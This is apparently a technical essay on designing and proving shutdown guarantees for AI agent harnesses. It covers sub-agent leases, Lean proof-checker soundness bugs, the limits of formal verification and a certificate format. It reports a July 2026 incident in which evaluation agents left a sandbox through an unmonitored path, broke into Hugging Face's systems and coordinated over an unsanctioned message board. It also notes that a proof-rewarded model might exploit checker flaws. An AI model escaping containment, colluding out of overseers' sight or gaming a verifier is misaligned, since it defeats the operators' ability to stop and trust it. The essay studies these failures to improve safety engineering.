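Leases can add up if every agent may give its sub-agents a fresh 60 seconds, even in the last moment of its own lease. A sub-agent's lease could then end 120 seconds after the operator's last renewal, and its own sub-agent's lease after 180 seconds. With a final 30-second call, the limit for these three levels would be about 210 seconds, and a chain of unlimited length would have no time limit.

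Agents can solve this by granting sub-agents no more time than they have left themselves. An agent with 15 seconds left can grant at most 15 seconds, which the sub-agent counts from when it made the request. No lease can outlast the one it came from, except by the small difference between clocks. The 90.1-second bound therefore holds however deeply sub-agents are nested, and the operator doesn't need to know how many exist.

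### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The calculation is simple, but a real system has to meet several assumptions:

- *Renewal really stops.* A stop order must still reach whoever issues the leases. If a program renews them automatically without checking for stop orders, they never expire.
- *Something enforces the lease.* A faulty sub-agent might ignore its own expired permission, so the tools should check it too.
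- *The clock error has a limit.* A computer that suspends a sub-agent for an hour may suspend its clock as well.
- *The check and the start of the call happen together.* If the computer pauses the program after the check, the call can go out long after the lease has expired.
- *No effect outlasts its call.* The 30-second limit must apply to the tool's work, not just to how long the sub-agent waits.

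If the tool checks the lease when a call arrives, it can reject calls from a sub-agent that ignores its lease, and calls that arrive late because the sub-agent paused after checking the lease itself. But the tool must then determine when the lease has ended. If the lease states a time of day and the tool's clock is five minutes behind, the sub-agent can keep making calls for five minutes after that time.

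Scheduled jobs outlast the calls that create them, so they violate the last assumption unless the designer treats them as sub-agents. A nightly job comes under the lease only if the cloud service checks for a valid lease each time the job starts, instead of giving the job a permanent password. Whoever wants the job to run every night then needs something to keep renewing the lease, and the operator must be able to stop the renewals too.

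A shorter lease stops agents sooner, but a 10-second lease lowers the bound only to about 40 seconds, because the longest call still takes 30. Any network failure longer than ten seconds would also stop healthy agents. If 10,000 sub-agents each renewed every five seconds, the issuer would have to answer 2,000 requests per second.

Leases can also cut work off in the middle. If an agent needs two calls of up to 30 seconds each, it should begin the first only with more than 30 seconds left, so that it can begin the second before the lease expires. But if the second call fails, the agent has no permission left to undo the first. The *Five-Plane* architecture suggests a rule that would help, in which a policy that authorises an action also authorises its compensating action if the conditions for the original action no longer hold. A separate recovery program could keep this narrower permission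 after the agent's lease expires, limited to refunds and cancellations for effects on the harness's list. Its calls would need their own time limit, like any clean-up calls. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured whether a system can undo an agent's outside effects once the agent's authority has lapsed.

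## What can still go wrong after the proof is finished?

Suppose engineers have proved that no sub-agent can begin a call after its lease expires, and a proof checker has accepted the argument. The agent might still act after a stop. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof makes the deployed system safe:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs.
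2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The definitions say what their authors meant.
4. The description matches the deployed system.

The proof relies on all four without establishing any of them, so they belong to its trusted base. Mathematicians also depend on the first three, and thousands of proofs share the same checker and theory. But engineers have to judge the match between description and system afresh for every system, and attackers will look for mistakes.

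### A checker that accepts false proofs

The proof assistant Lean uses a component called the kernel to check finished proofs. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems found several ways to make it accept a proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Any claim follows from False, including "this harness sends nothing after a stop".

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug didn't affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be meant to deceive.

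A bug that the developers fixed six days later did get past Comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

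A second, independently written checker helps, but not always. The checker nanoda didn't have the Collatz bug. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single proof can exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in the second checker, as Kumar demonstrated with nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models. Nanoda accepted the false proof from one of these too. Another came from how Lean manages memory, so a checker can fail even when its logic is right.

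Those three routes all require deliberately constructed input, so an engineer writing an honest proof is unlikely to use one by accident. The risk is greater when an AI writes the proof. For a model rewarded for every accepted proof, exploiting a flaw in the checker may be easier than proving the claim. Rechecking a proof usually takes little computation, so a company can keep its stop proof and recheck it whenever the developers fix the kernel.

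Researchers can also verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean and a partial proof that it is correct. The work had already exposed one soundness bug.

Even a perfect kernel wouldn't be enough. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a tiny proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous. The trick exploited a mismatch outside the kernel, between the mathematical definition of a function that extracts part of a text and the compiled version of that function. A harness written in Lean could have the same problem, because the proof would be about the definition while the computer ran the compiled version.

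### Could the theory itself be wrong?

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a safety proof in it doesn't show that the agent is safe. Engineers have to assume the theory is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions, since every proof relies on the same assumption and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

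Kang and Kim show that a consistent theory never proves a false safety claim. Suppose a theory proves that the harness never sends a call after a stop, but some run does send one. That run is finite, so the theory can also prove, step by step, that it happens, which makes the theory inconsistent.

A consistent theory can still prove "the harness eventually stops" when it is false, because no finite run can refute that claim. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that a program searching ordinary arithmetic for a contradiction will find one and stop, but the program will actually run forever. Nobody would choose such a theory on purpose, but the example is another reason to put a deadline in the claim. A single late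 run would refute "the harness stops within 30 seconds", so consistency is enough to trust a proof of that claim.

### Bugs in verified systems

A definition can be precise and still leave out something important. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A system that admits a thief with a stolen password still satisfies that specification. The vacuous property in the containment proofs was a similar failure, because it restricted only an empty list. A proof checker can't detect these mistakes, so people have to read the definitions.

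*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the guarantees. According to the abstract, quoted by Jones (2017) on a mailing list, the bugs arose because assumptions that the verified parts relied on did not hold.

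In a longer passage that Faria (2017) quoted in reply, Fonseca and colleagues say that all the bugs they found were in the specification, auxiliary tools, or the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. They spent more than eight months looking and found none in the verified protocols. This is encouraging evidence that verification works for the parts it covers, although three research systems are a small sample.

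An agent harness also has a shim layer, which includes the code that turns the model's text into a typed action, sends the call over the network and saves the stop flag to disk. Engineers should test this code especially thoroughly, since its bugs won't show up in a proof about the rules in the middle.

The specification should also be tested. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT teaching notes, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request takes effect at most once. For an agent that makes payments, this determines whether a retry after a stop can charge a customer twice.

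Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified the C code of the seL4 kernel on the assumption that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, as they state in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Later work checked the compiled code for some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those, but the hardware still does. The seL4 project also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy.

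If only one bit distinguishes "stopping" from "running", a hardware fault that flips it could undo a stop. The designer can reduce this risk by storing "running" as a long pattern of bits and treating any other value as an order to stop. Most random faults would then stop the agent instead of restarting it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents in a sandbox it had tested, but the sandbox had a path to the outside that its monitor did not cover. Agents left through that path and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof for the sandbox as its testers understood it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

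The agents were also less separate than the design assumed. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, one of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose.

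If agents can exchange messages that the description omits, separate proofs about each agent no longer amount to a proof about the group. For example, an operator could stop one agent completely while another continued the stopped agent's work from shared notes.

OpenAI's technical report says that by 23 July the company had reports that it had shut down all work involving the main family of models. It then found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. No proof about one harness would prevent this failure, which happened because the company's list of running systems was incomplete.

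OpenAI concludes that establishing security invariants once is not enough, because people keep changing production systems and may open gaps by accident. It recommends using AI agents to attack the company's own systems continuously. These attacks complement a proof because they can reveal parts of the real system that the proof's description of it leaves out.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

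Researchers disagree about how much proofs can guarantee beyond software. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can guarantee control of highly capable AI, because no AI can do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if given a proof that the program meets certain specifications.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), divide the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in that world model, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the world.

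Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. According to Dickson, the most important threats involve systems too complex to model, and nobody can measure their starting conditions accurately enough. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in the human body.

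A world model can be inaccurate and still support a safety proof if it errs only on the side of caution, which requires engineers to put a limit on the worst case. In the verified train controllers, for example, the formulas may overestimate the stopping distance but never underestimate it. Nobody can put a limit on the worst case for an unfamiliar sequence, and a model conservative enough to guarantee safety would probably forbid all such sequences.

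It may be better to prove something smaller, for instance that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. Experts still have to decide what belongs on the list, but the proof no longer requires any biology. Designers can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and stop the AI when the two disagree. However, this check depends on safe interruption, because the AI would have to stop safely in a situation that its designers had just failed to predict.

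The Lean bugs also weaken Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. A false theorem has no valid proof, but AI systems have already helped people find false "proofs" that a checker accepted. Keeping the checker small and using several checkers makes it harder, but still possible, to get a false proof accepted.

Dickson's objection is strong against any claim to prove that an AI will never cause harm. Most of what a stop proof must show is more modest:

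| Obligation | What engineers can prove about the software | What they must know about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No permitted action changes the mode | Whether the agent can persuade or trick the people who control the switch |
| Response | No call begins after the mode changes | How long the order takes to arrive, and whether tools keep working after a timeout |
| Safe rest | The harness has a record of every unfinished task | Which conditions are harmful, and whether the clean-up works |
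| Permanence | The harness stays stopped through a crash and a reboot | Whether somebody can start another copy elsewhere |
| Reach | Every sub-agent that the harness started has ended | Which jobs other companies' computers are still running |

Most of the work on access, response, permanence and reach is about software, and the missing facts are mainly about other computers and the people who run them. Engineers can make some of these facts unnecessary with a safer design. For example, if they use expiring leases, they don't need to know that a stop message arrived.

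Proving safe rest always requires a description of the world, which is much harder to write in some cases than in others. If an agent edits files in a temporary copy, the operator can discard the copy, so a model of the file system is enough. If an agent adjusts a patient's insulin pump, the pump may continue at the last rate after the agent stops, and whether that is harmless depends on the patient's body. Dickson's objection applies fully here. Engineers could prove that the pump returns to a rate set by a doctor, but not that the rate is right for the patient.

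### Will anyone give the order?

All these proofs describe what happens after a stop order, and none shows that anyone will give one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

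Perez examined 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, and set aside 187 in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete didn't count. None of these incidents involved a system that would have been impossible to stop even in principle:

| Why there was no stop | Incidents | Share of the 972 |
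|---|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but didn't | 340 | 35% |
| The technology existed, but the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 52% |
| The technology was missing | 126 | 13% |

An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the 241 incidents in which anything did. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

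Missing authority was the most common cause overall, but Perez found that the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems, as it was for physical harms. Agentic incidents were rare in the database, and the category includes self-driving cars, so this finding is weak evidence about software agents.

The split between legal and technical causes is also uncertain. Two language models classified the incidents independently and agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules fixed in advance. The database is also biased, because an agent stopped before it does any damage may never appear in it. The true share of failed stops is therefore probably lower than 80%.

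The July incident shows that a stop order can come late even at a company with the power to give it, and a proved response time of 30 seconds would not shorten that delay. On 27 June, after an alert about unusual network activity, on-call staff at OpenAI traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline, and it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, 22 days after the first decision.

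Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alert didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Perez treats what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts as design questions separate from the stopping mechanism, and both seem to have mattered here.

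A company could set certain alerts to stop the agent automatically unless a named person approves continuing within an hour. Engineers could then prove that the harness follows this rule, but not that an alert will sound whenever the agent does something dangerous or that the named person will make the right decision.

### What a shutdown certificate should state

A company that has proved a stopping guarantee could publish it as a short certificate. For the example harness, in the design where calls run in parallel and sub-agents end in parallel, it might read:

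| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Digital fingerprints of the harness code, its settings and its list of tools, with the versions of the proof checkers |
| Property | After a stop order takes effect, the harness sends no call until an authorised restart. It reaches stopped mode with no call in the sent state and no sub-agent alive. |
| Assumptions | Every effect passes through the ten slots. Each tool stops working when its call times out. The harness can end any sub-agent within 5 seconds. The clock and hardware work. |
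| Time bound | 35 seconds from the change of mode, plus the time the order takes to arrive |
| Voided by | Any change to the code, settings or tools; a relevant bug in the proof checker; an effect that the harness has no record of sending |

The version entry doesn't include the model, so the company can replace the model without voiding the certificate, but adding a tool would void it. A separate program should compare the fingerprints before each start and block any harness that doesn't match.

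The property doesn't include safe rest, and the certificate should say so plainly, since many readers would assume that "stopped" means "harmless".

If a bug in the proof checker voids the certificate, the company can often restore it the same day by rechecking the proof with a fixed version. An effect with no matching record also voids the certificate, and is much more serious. It suggests that the agent has a route to the outside world that is missing from the description, and the company has no reason to believe that a stop order will close that route.
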